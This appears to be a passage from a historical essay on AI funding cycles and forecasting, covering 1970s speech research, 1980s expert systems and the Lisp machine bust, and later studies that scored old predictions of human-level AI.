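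Harpy used a prebuilt network of all the sentences it would accept and the ways people might pronounce them. As it processed a recording, it followed many paths through the network at once. At each step it kept the path that best matched the sound and any others that scored nearly as well, and dropped the rest. This method, called beam search, can lose the correct sentence, but it avoids both following every path and choosing one too early.

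The grammar also made the task much easier. On average, only about 33 words could come next at any point in a sentence, so a five-word sequence had about 39 million possibilities. If any of the 1,011 words could have come next, it would have had about 10^15. Users had to keep to the permitted sentences, which were requests for documents from a library of abstracts. Harpy also needed more than a minute to process each second of speech on the team's computer. The speed target was set for a much faster machine that researchers expected to have later.

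The 1971 group had asked for an artificial grammar without specifying how restrictive it could be. Other teams chose harder grammars. A system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman allowed about 195 possible next words and understood only 44 per cent of its test sentences. Without a common test, nobody could say how much of Harpy's advantage came from better methods and how much from an easier task.

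The teams gave their final demonstrations in 1976, at the end of the planned five years, although popular accounts often state that ARPA cancelled the work in 1974. The disputed results gave ARPA a technical reason not to start the second programme that researchers had expected. The system was also too slow and its grammar too rigid to be of use to, say, a pilot, and by then Heilmeier was looking for military uses. It is hard to tell which consideration mattered most.

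Harpy is also a test of Lighthill's pessimism. He had written in 1972 that spending on the recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and that learning from a series of speakers seemed feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Four years later Harpy, with a vocabulary a hundred times larger, adapted to new speakers. But it worked because its builders had restricted the subject and put detailed knowledge of it into the network, as Lighthill thought the builders of successful programs had to do.

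### Haigh's case against a first winter

Haigh's main evidence that the 1970s were not an AI winter is the growth in membership of SIGART, the AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the leading American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500.

SIGART's membership grew by about 23 per cent a year through what should have been the worst of the winter, compared with about 19 per cent a year in the previous four years. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, so general enthusiasm for computing can't explain the rise. By 1978, one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

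Haigh also cites as evidence that nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in Google's collection of scanned books from 1970 to 1980. The phrase's use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age. The counts include books critical of AI, so they measure attention rather than approval.

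Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford at the time, told the historian Daniel Crevier that researchers had made ARPA promises they could not keep. They felt unable to promise less in their next proposal than in the last, so they promised more. Moravec had also heard that officials wanted to teach some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. This was hearsay recalled many years later, but Moravec was well placed to notice the mood as a student in one of the main ARPA laboratories.

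Haigh has a good explanation for the difference. The change most affected the few laboratories that had received ARPA's large, informal grants, and researchers at those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. At the 1977 conference, six of the nine invited papers came from Simon, Minsky, McCarthy, or people taught by Simon or one of his students. If their laboratories had a bad decade, later readers of their accounts would naturally think the whole field did.

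Membership figures can't show how severe the downturn was. Joining SIGART cost little and required no job in AI, so the 3,500 members included students, programmers and people from other fields who wanted to read the newsletter. The figures don't cover grants, salaries or what members expected of the field. SIGART was also mainly American, so its membership can't show whether British research recovered.

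Growth can make a shortage of money worse. Suppose, as an illustration, that the number of researchers had almost tripled between 1973 and 1978, as SIGART's membership did, while total funding stayed the same. Each researcher would have had about a third as much money in 1978 as in 1973, and most would have complained about cuts.

The membership figures rule out a general collapse of interest in AI, though particular laboratories could still have lost much of their funding. If a winter requires both funding and interest to fall, the United States did not have one in the 1970s. The case for a winter in Britain is stronger, but it is hard to say how strong without figures for the cuts.

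### Technical results and politics

Comparing countries helps to separate the effect of the AI programs from the effect of politics. Technical results alone can't explain why Britain, the United States and Japan made such different decisions. British and American officials could read the same papers and see the same weaknesses in 1972, but the British council lost confidence in basic AI while ARPA was one year into a five-year programme on speech. The Japanese government, as Lighthill noted, had just announced £40 million for automating factory assembly.

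The limits of existing programs influenced what Lighthill wrote. If a program had been able to converse about a whole town as well as Winograd's did about a table of blocks, the survey would have been much harder to write. A careful reader of the literature could have predicted that an outsider would find general-purpose programs disappointing. But that reader would not have learned from the literature that Gregory had left Edinburgh, that the Council was worried about the price of a PDP-10, or that Flowers would choose someone with Lighthill's views on useful science.

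The Mansfield Amendment had even less to do with the quality of AI. It came from an argument about the Vietnam War and the military's power over universities, and it covered all kinds of military research.

A forecaster who in 1971 had correctly predicted Harpy's speech recognition results would probably still have expected a second programme. Predicting that there would be none also required knowing who would run ARPA in 1976.

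## 1980–1993: expert systems, a downturn that was forecast

AI became a business in the 1980s, and much of that business had collapsed by 1993. This time several prominent researchers had publicly warned of trouble, and one warning was detailed enough to check point by point.

### How an expert system works

Most of the new companies sold expert systems, or the tools and computers for building them. An expert system combines facts about a case, if-then rules, and a program called an inference engine that decides which rule to apply next. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) quotes a rule from Mycin, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to help doctors choose antibiotics. Under this rule, if a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained sample shows no organisms, and the patient has serious burns, then there is "suggestive evidence" that a particular bacterium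 is among the causes.

Three invented rules for checking computer orders show how such a system runs:

1. If a disk drive has no controller, add one to the order.
2. If a controller has no place and a slot is free, put it in the slot.
3. If a controller has no place and no slot is free, add a cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive without a controller, and one slot is free. Only the first rule matches, so the engine adds a controller. Then the second rule matches, and the engine puts the controller in the slot. No other rule matches, so the engine stops. The programmer didn't have to specify the sequence of steps.

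If an engineer then adds a rule that reserves the last slot for a network card, the controller has no slot. The third rule matches, and customers start paying for an extra cabinet, although nobody changed the cabinet rule. A system with 250 rules has about 31,000 pairs that might interfere like this, and one with 6,200 has about 19 million. Builders can group the rules so that only those for the current task apply, but they can't check every combination.

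### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system checked computer orders. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique and some lacked essential parts. DEC had tried and failed to automate the checking with ordinary programs. In December 1978 John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University offered to try. His program, R1, which DEC later called XCON, took an order for a VAX computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams showing where each part went.

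John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) estimates that a typical order took 1,000 steps, with about three possible paths at each. That gives roughly 10^477 sequences, far too many to search. R1 searched very little, because its rules usually contained enough knowledge to get each step right before going on to the next. Lighthill had credited the success of Dendral, the chemistry program, to the same kind of detailed knowledge.

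The first version had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had 750 rules. The 500 added rules, twice the original number, were for special cases. Six experts then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that DEC's own staff never specified.

DEC started using R1 and expected it to get at least 90 per cent of orders right soon afterwards. But from May to December 1980, the factories reported problems with about 40 per cent of orders. Roughly a fifth of these reports were misunderstandings. The rest came from wrong rules, missing rules, faulty component descriptions or data entry errors. The fifty orders used to test R1 had been too small a sample of what customers might ask for.

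R1 also had no information about the world beyond its rules. It laid out a computer's cabinets in a straight line, as if rooms had unlimited length, so it could not work out the length of some cables. Fixing this took about 100 more rules. The same kind of mistake could be dangerous in medicine. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that Mycin would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for a patient with cholera, though the patient would die of the diarrhoea long before the treatment ended.

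By 1987 DEC's R1 program had about 6,200 rules, and DEC changed roughly half of them every year. Stephen Polit, a DEC engineer, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that upkeep is probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's staff needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain R1 themselves. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, according to Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*.

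DEC could afford its 59 specialists. It claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, while *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* gives $25 million for XCON alone. If each specialist cost $100,000 a year, a round figure for illustration, the total was about $6 million, well below either estimate. Other companies had less to gain. The chemical company DuPont was using 100 expert systems by 1988 and saved about $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system. At the same assumed cost, that would pay for one specialist per system.

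### An industry, and three government programmes

Muehlhauser quotes a textbook estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Phillips gives much lower figures and warns that reputable magazines published widely different figures for the same year. Sales of expert systems reached $74 million in 1985. By 1986, investors had put about $72 million into just four of the companies selling tools for building expert systems.

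In 1986, analysts forecast that the AI market would be worth between $2 billion and $12 billion in 1990. Actual revenue was around $400 million, so the lowest forecast was about five times the actual figure and the highest about thirty times. These forecasts are better evidence of what people expected from this boom than anything written about human-level AI, because they were for a specific year only four years away, and customers and investors were relying on them.

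Other evidence also suggests that the excitement was about products. Muehlhauser found only a few forecasts of human-level AI from the period. These forecasts, by Hans Moravec and the AI researcher David Waltz, extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but most of it described how hard it was to make even simple programs work.

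Governments had larger ambitions. The budgets below are approximate.

| Programme | Aim | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | Computers that reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language | More than ¥50 billion, or about $400 million | Working parallel computers, but little commercial use |
| Strategic Computing, United States, 1983–1993 | Military uses of AI, such as vehicles that drive themselves, and faster computers to run them | $1 billion | Good progress in speech recognition; other projects disappointed |
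| Alvey, Britain, 1983–1988 | Expert systems, chips, speech technology and better ways of writing software | £350 million, £150 million of it from industry | New money for AI research after the Lighthill cuts, but few new companies |

Japan's announcement in 1981 prompted the other two. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who had led the work on Dendral, campaigned for a large American response and wrote a popular book about the Japanese threat with Pamela McCorduck. He was a leading expert, but he had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two of the companies that stood to gain. Phillips concludes that Feigenbaum's fears of Japanese superiority were unfounded.

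Strategic Computing rested on the assumption that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. In 1955, by contrast, the Dartmouth group had blamed slow progress on a shortage of good programs.

One project of the period, Doug Lenat's Cyc, did aim at general intelligence. An American industrial consortium funded it from the early 1980s. Lenat wanted to give a computer the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked by writing the "universal encyclopedia" that Bar-Hillel had called impossible. He estimated that the first stage would take 2,000 years of human work, after which the program would learn the rest by reading. Cyc now has some 30 million rules, but it never became the system he had imagined.

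### Warnings from 1976 to 1984

In 1976 Drew McDermott (not the McDermott who wrote R1) published a satirical paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". Among other things, he criticized programmers for giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL without evidence that the parts did anything of the kind. He called this using "wishful mnemonics", as Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* explains. He suggested that programmers try a meaningless name such as G0034 and see whether anyone still believed the part understood something. Bellman had complained about Simon's vocabulary on similar grounds in 1958. McDermott admitted making the same mistakes himself, according to Jocelyn Ireson-Paine's summary of the paper, which has the same title. He was worried about the field's credibility and made no forecast about money.

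Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, came closer to a forecast in the 1982 Fortune article. He said that when money was scarce, researchers had become locked into exaggerating more and more. Now he feared that a fad would create romantic expectations and then great disappointment, "as happened before".

Two years later Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank of Yale University told the same magazine that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. They thought real advances would need new ideas. Their technical judgment was clear and contradicted the assumption behind Strategic Computing, but neither they nor Winston said when sales or funding would fall.

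### The panel that named the AI winter

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel held in August 1984 at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual conference in Austin, Texas. The chair, Drew McDermott, described deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than about four years. In his worst case for 1989, Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, Japan's project would go nowhere, every new company would fail, large firms would lose interest, and nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

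McDermott immediately added that he thought neither the scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely, though people quote this passage as a prophecy.

Schank was the most pessimistic speaker. Large companies such as Xerox and Texas Instruments were setting up AI groups, he said, but there weren't enough trained people to staff them, so some groups consisted of people who had only read a book about AI. He predicted that the groups would produce less than their companies expected, that the companies' presidents would complain to Defense Department officials senior to those running ARPA, and that research would then lose its funding. He didn't say when this would happen. He also worried that researchers were leaving science to build products. An ARPA official had told him that the agency had more money than it had scientists to spend it on.

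Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among the makers of AI computers and expert systems in the "not too distant future". But he thought there would be enough successes to keep people interested, and that government funding would continue and probably grow.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University predicted an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink without bursting, and thought the next four or five years would be among the most exciting ever for research. But he also identified a technical mistake others were making, which was to see a system work and conclude that 30,000 rules or a faster computer would solve the remaining problems.

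John McDermott doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that people might misjudge what the systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, or how often a finished system would make mistakes, but that in each case those who got something useful would adjust their expectations and carry on. Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at the magazine Science, thought the sensational coverage would fade and doubted that it had much effect on serious decision makers.

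A mathematician in the audience reasoned from base rates. He said that most high-technology fields go through booms and busts, and that mathematics itself had gone from a shortage of PhDs in the early 1960s to a glut by the end of the decade. He thought AI seemed to be in a boom that a bust might follow. He expected the field to survive, but said many people in the room might lose their places in it.

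### Lisp machines and the bust

The hardware companies were the first to get into serious trouble. Most AI researchers programmed in Lisp, a language that labels each piece of data with its type. Ordinary computers of the 1970s ran Lisp slowly and had too little memory for large programs, so researchers at MIT designed a computer for it. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., began selling versions in the early 1980s, at first for $100,000 or more. By 1986 the market was worth about $200 million a year, and Symbolics had 58 per cent of it.

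Specialised computers were hard to keep competitive because ordinary ones kept getting faster. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, a machine that starts out four times faster loses its lead in three years unless its maker improves it just as quickly. The makers of ordinary chips also had far more money for research. The price of a Symbolics Lisp machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years, but it still cost about twice as much as a Sun Microsystems workstation. Tom Knight, one of its designers, maintained that the Symbolics machine was much better to work with. According to Phillips, though, everyone who wanted a Lisp machine had one by 1987.

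Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987, after taking $40 million from investors. Xerox closed its AI computer business in 1989, and Texas Instruments stopped making Lisp machines in 1991. Symbolics lasted until January 1993.

The software companies had a different problem. Their customers bought tools and then discovered that they lacked the skills to build working systems with them. Systems written in Lisp also had trouble exchanging data with a company's other programs. Phillips writes that customers put very few of the decade's expert systems into use, though DuPont's hundred were exceptions. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also began as ambitious university and industrial prototypes and reached the market through new companies at about the same time. Databases became a standard part of business computing, and Oracle grew into one of the world's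 most successful firms. An investor in 1984 could not easily have told from their origins which of the two technologies would last.

DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. New AI spending under Strategic Computing ended in 1988, according to the list of dates in *AI winter*. The cuts also hurt companies, because government laboratories and contractors had been some of their best customers.

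The slump lasted for years. Grosz (2005), in *Whither AI*, recalls that in 1993–95 people in the field were still worried about an AI winter. The slump was not worldwide, however, as AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### Scoring the warnings

Haigh writes that by the end of the decade the disaster was happening "just as described" in 1984, but the details did not match the 1984 description that closely.

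| Drew McDermott's worst case for 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses as its vehicles fail | Largely true: DARPA dropped the vehicle in 1987 and then moved money to other kinds of computing |
| The Fifth Generation fails and Japan immediately leaves computing | False: the project fell short of its goals but ran until 1992 |
| Every new company fails | False: some did, but the four leading sellers of expert-system tools all survived in some form until at least 1999 |
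| Large companies lose interest | Partly true, and mostly later: Texas Instruments stayed until 1991 |
| Nobody can get money for AI | False: federal spending on AI was still rising in 1988 |
| Researchers rename their projects | True: many avoided the term "AI" well into the 1990s |

The scenario was specific and dated, but its author didn't believe it. Schank did expect serious damage but gave no checkable date. Winston's warning came five years before the first big bankruptcy, and an investor who acted on it in 1982 would have missed the whole boom.

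Extrapolating from the past rate of downturns would have predicted the timing about as well as the panel did. By 1984 AI had been through one downturn in 28 years, if the disputed one of the 1970s counts. At that rate, the chance of another beginning within five years was about 17 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would have been better, but no speaker on the panel gave a probability.

The causes also differed somewhat from those the panel discussed. Phillips and Haigh give no evidence that angry company presidents persuaded the Pentagon to cut research, as Schank had feared. Haigh attributes DARPA's retreat to disappointing projects, general budget cuts and new leaders who preferred high-performance computing. Cheaper ordinary computers ruined the Lisp machine makers, and nobody on the panel mentioned them, though the trend had been well known for years. Ohlander came closest when he predicted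 a shakeout in AI computers, but he was too optimistic about DARPA, his own agency.

Later accounts have also embellished the story. *AI winter* credits the 1984 warning to Schank and Minsky and describes a chain reaction in which pessimism among researchers spreads to the press and then leads to cuts. But the transcript doesn't list Minsky as a panellist, and Schank called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant".

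### Why the warnings changed so little

The people who gave the warnings did not control the spending, and many of those who could have slowed it were profiting from it. Company executives had no reason to correct exaggerated articles that brought them customers and investors. Even Schank had started a company. Ohlander said the field was "pretty much riding the whirlwind" and doubted that anyone could do much.

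One company's caution would not have helped much either. A business manager in the audience said that his firm was choosing modest projects and already avoiding the terms "AI" and "expert systems". That may have protected his firm, but it could not stop others from promising too much. Greater caution also would not have protected the Lisp machine makers from competition from cheaper computers.

Press reports conflicted, and several wrongly suggested that the AI boom was over. The San Francisco Chronicle reported in February 1985 that AI was out of favour with investors, and in August that it was one of the likeliest areas for fast growth.

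Memories of the 1960s made some researchers more cautious. Winston explicitly warned about the past repeating itself, and Drew McDermott noticed that the uneasy people were those who had been in the field longest. Schank recalled that ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much. Schank had thought he could do it all in ten years, and now admitted that fifty might not be enough. Such experiences probably help explain why so few people in the 1980s forecast human-level AI.

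But some people who remembered earlier failures didn't expect another. Chandrasekaran rejected a comparison with the collapse of machine translation because he thought AI now had many more solid ideas behind it. An audience member asked Ohlander whether DARPA might abandon its new work on speech, as it had in the 1970s. He replied that officials had given up the earlier programme for new things they wanted to do, and put the chances of this happening again at "nil". DARPA did keep its speech research, but about four years later its leaders cut back much of the rest of Strategic Computing in favour of something new.

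## 2012–2019: researchers score the old forecasts

Schank's admission that fifty years might not be enough was unusual, because few AI forecasters went back to check their predictions. Researchers began systematically comparing old forecasts only in the 2010s. Some of those forecasts came from surveys of experts. Others were dates that individuals had chosen to publish, and these account for much of the field's reputation for wild optimism.

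### RAND's Delphi study

Between June 1963 and January 1964, the RAND Corporation asked experts about developments up to fifty years ahead. It used the Delphi method, which RAND had invented to collect expert judgment without a meeting, where a persuasive or senior person can sway the rest. Gordon and Helmer (1964) explain in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that each panel member answers a questionnaire alone, sees a summary of everyone's answers, and then answers again. The organisers ask members who disagree with the majority for their reasons and pass these on to the others. RAND approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one of the four questionnaires. About half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it.

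One of the six panels covered automation. Its members proposed developments, then estimated the probability of each happening in various periods. Gordon and Helmer used these estimates to calculate the year by which each member gave a development a 50% chance of happening, and reported the median.

| Development | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Machines translate between languages with correct grammar | Mid- to late 1970s | Late: neural networks managed it for major languages in the 2010s |
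| Automation of office work and services displaces 25 per cent of the workforce | Mid- to late 1970s | No: employment in offices and services grew for decades afterwards |
| Computers widely make decisions for managers and national planners | 1979 | Unclear: computers set many prices and schedules, but people still do most planning |
| Machines interpret medical symptoms | 1980s | Partly: Mycin did this for a few infections in the 1970s, but hospitals didn't adopt it |
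| A machine understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | At least thirty years late |
| A direct link between brain and computer extends a person's intelligence | 2010 | No: implants let some paralysed people control computers, but don't make anyone cleverer |

Where the wording is clear enough to check, the panel mostly expected things too early.

Repeated questioning made the panel more confident but less accurate about the IQ machine. In the third round the median was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then explained that a machine would count as understanding a test if it could answer questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. In the final round the median moved to 1990, and the middle half shrank to 1984–2000. No program could take such a test in ordinary English until the large language models of the 2020s. The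 earlier range came close to including the right date, while the final one missed it by more than twenty years. The narrowing probably came partly from the clearer wording, not only from pressure to agree.

The panels disagreed more about distant events. When the median answer put an event x years away, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x. For an event with a median date of 2000, 36 years ahead, that meant a range of about 1988 to 2024.

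Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and they admitted asking for a single date for things that were bound to happen gradually. They also warned that a study like theirs could not predict unexpected breakthroughs.

### The 1972 poll

The earliest known poll on human-level AI dates from 1972. Michie published the results from 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. They estimated how long it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. By Muehlhauser's reading of the results, 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent later than that. (The total is 101, presumably because of rounding.)

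The 27 per cent had been proved wrong by 1992 and the 32 per cent by 2022. The largest group, which answered "more than 50 years", was right whether or not the systems of 2026 count as reaching the adult human level. But that answer was the easiest to get right, because it covered everything from 51 years to never. The respondents also don't seem to have given probabilities, so their answers don't show how confident they were.

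Michie wrote that an "objective basis is lacking at present" for predicting the rate of development, so he could only record samples of opinion. But he had also proposed something more useful than a date, a list of seven abilities that a small working model of an intelligent system should combine. These included making plans, recovering when a plan fails, and learning general rules from its own successes and failures. A model that worked in the laboratory would suggest that the larger goal was feasible. In 1973 he could find each ability in some experimental program. He thought the most primitive complete models were "not very far off", but that the ability to learn general rules was the least understood. That was a good judgment, because this ability later transformed the field.

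*Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) applied the Delphi method to AI and its social effects. It also includes a table that appears to reprint the results of the 1972 poll, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. A later database of forecasts listed the table as a separate survey.

The people polled in 1972 don't fit early AI researchers' reputation for absurd optimism. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that their median answer was fifty years, while the medians in most later surveys were thirty to forty. The poll apparently offered only five answers, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded it up to fifty. Even so, the respondents were no more optimistic than researchers four decades later.

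Grace counted 63 answers to the 1972 poll question, while the main database of forecasts had only eleven other predictions from before 1980. If the poll and the individual forecasts disagree, the individual forecasts are more likely to be unrepresentative. People who make public statements about AI tend to be more optimistic than those who don't. By 1972, researchers had also had sixteen years since the Dartmouth workshop to see how slow progress was. Readers can't use the poll to separate these two explanations because nobody had asked the same question in 1960.

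### Ninety-five dates

Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an AI risk research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built that database by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used these 95 to test some popular beliefs about AI forecasts.

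To make the forecasts comparable, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median of a group's forecasts. He did not adjust dates given for partial AI or for AI far beyond human ability. Gaps of fifty years between the resulting dates were common.

Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular belief that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and the forecast date was within five years of the expected death in only 12 of them.

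Another claim is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work look important and far enough off that nobody will check in time. This claim fit the data better. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 (36 per cent) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts were nearly indistinguishable, with 34 per cent of expert forecasts and 39 per cent of non-expert forecasts in that range. This became one of the paper's best-known findings, but it was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had reached the forecast, in which "expert authority" mostly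 meant an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. As a result, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and three others were in both groups, and Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the disputed Life article about Shakey, counted as an expert.

Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

| Forecaster | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
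|---|---|---|
| Researchers who work specifically on human-level general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but the corrected figures suggest the opposite of the original finding. Researchers who worked on human-level AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Presumably people who think a goal is close are more willing to spend a career on it.

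The comparison with failed forecasts has a different problem, which is that the failed forecasts were not a fair sample. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 forecasts whose dates had passed, and thought it was a bad sign that they looked so much like the rest. But by 2012 no machine had fulfilled any forecast in the database, so every forecast had either failed or was still open, and only those with short enough horizons had had time to fail.

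The clustering around twenty years doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong either. Someone who said in 2011 or 2012 that AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting a date between 2027 and 2037, which is still in the future. It would count heavily against the forecasters if the same people had kept postponing their dates, as Good did in the 1960s, but a chart that mixes many forecasters can't show whether they did.

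Armstrong and Sotala's general reasons for distrusting such dates hold up better than their statistics. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when they repeat similar tasks and quickly learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI does it a few times in a career and may never learn the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress by "grind", meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Managers can often estimate how long grind will take. They gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that needs insight, and asked how anyone would estimate the time to a proof. Alpöge and Claude's proof came fourteen years later, so a good estimate in 2012 would also have had to allow for progress in AI.

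Armstrong and Sotala later turned from statistics to individual cases. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), written with ÓhÉigeartaigh, examined five predictions in detail, including the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique.

### Where the forecasts came from

Many of the forecasts came from the same circles, which is a bigger problem than the spreadsheet error. Muehlhauser sorted a trimmed version of this database containing 65 forecasts, and about 70 per cent of them came from the earliest AI scientists, the futurists of the 1990s and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed.

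His printed counts contain an error. They are 5, 18 and 23 for the three groups and 29 for everyone else, which adds up to 75 instead of 65. The three groups total 46, which is 71 per cent of 65 and matches his percentage, so the figure for everyone else should probably be 19.

The search may have caused much of this. Contractors working with MIRI assembled the collection, MIRI created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of the 1990s futurists co-founded MIRI. Muehlhauser suspects that searchers from another network, such as academic machine learning, would have found a somewhat different set. He found several suitable forecasts in his own reading that were missing from the collection.

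Kruel interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But they answered more or less the same questions at about the same time, so their 23 forecasts are closer to one small survey than to 23 separate historical forecasts. The whole collection has only five forecasts from the earliest AI scientists and three from the two decades after 1971, too few to support a claim about how AI forecasters have behaved since the 1950s.

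### Has AI always been overhyped?

People often argue that because people have always expected too much of AI, today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. Muehlhauser began his study because he kept hearing this argument.

The history only partly supports it. Muehlhauser places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and found few experts after that who discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility, even during the boom in expert systems. The record up to 1990 therefore contains one clear episode of excessive optimism about human-level AI among prominent researchers, followed by a long period when most of them said little about it.

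Those who accept the argument must still decide how much to discount forecasts, and a discount based on the most famous failures is likely to be too large for ordinary researchers' forecasts. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, and the true wait was more than three times as long. The median answer in the 1972 poll was fifty years, or 2022. Tripling the time allowed in every forecast would have improved Simon's, but it would have moved the poll's median to 2122.

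### What two booms can tell a forecaster

The financial version of the argument from past hype is that every AI boom has ended in a bust, so the next one will too. The usual account is that AI had two booms before 2012 and both ended badly.

Suppose that each boom has the same unknown probability, p, of ending in a bust, and that before looking at the history every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This starting assumption is called a uniform prior. If p is the chance of one bust, the chance of two in two booms is p². Large values of p explain the history better than small ones, so they gain weight in proportion to p². Multiplying by 3 makes the weights add up to 1:

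weight of p = 3p²

The estimated probability that the next boom ends in a bust is the average of p under these weights, which is 3/4. The chance that p is below x is x³, so the 95 per cent interval, which leaves out 2.5 per cent at each end, runs from about 0.29 to 0.99. The history is compatible with busts following nearly every boom or fewer than one in three.

The result also depends on whether the 1970s count as a winter. If they don't, there have been two booms and only one bust. Haigh doubts that they were a winter, and Muehlhauser notes that Nilsson's history of the field describes roughly 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". The computer designer Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" when he arrived in 1974, the year the winter supposedly began.

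| Record | Estimated chance of a bust next time | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two busts in two booms | 0.75 | 0.29 to 0.99 |
| One bust in two booms | 0.50 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Ten busts in ten booms (imaginary) | 0.92 | 0.72 to nearly 1 |

Reclassifying one decade moves the estimate from three in four to one in two. With ten cases, changing one would matter much less.

The calculation also assumes that booms are alike, though military grants to a few laboratories drove the 1960s boom and sales of software and specialized computers drove the 1980s boom. Historians may also be more likely to call a period a boom if a bust followed it, which would make busts look more inevitable than they are. The estimate also gives no date for a downturn. The two booms lasted about 24 years in total, or twelve years per downturn, so an investor who sold at the start of each boom because of the 3/4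 estimate would have missed many good years.

### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been across all kinds of subjects, and commissioned a new study. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from these forecasts.

Vague wording was one obstacle. One of his examples is a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". He asks whether a machine that was good only at IQ tests would count. The wording comes from Gordon and Helmer's summary of the RAND study. The automation panel had answered a much more precise question, which specified a score above 150 on a printed test, but Gordon and Helmer dropped that detail when they turned the results into a description of the year 2000. Other RAND items were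 vague from the start, such as "reliable weather forecasts" or a central data store with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions.

Some precise forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody kept the necessary statistics. Many also come without probabilities. Being right half the time is a good result for a forecaster who gave each forecast a 50 per cent chance, but a bad one for a forecaster who gave each a 90 per cent chance. The RAND study was better than most here, because its panels gave the year by which they thought an event had an even chance of happening.

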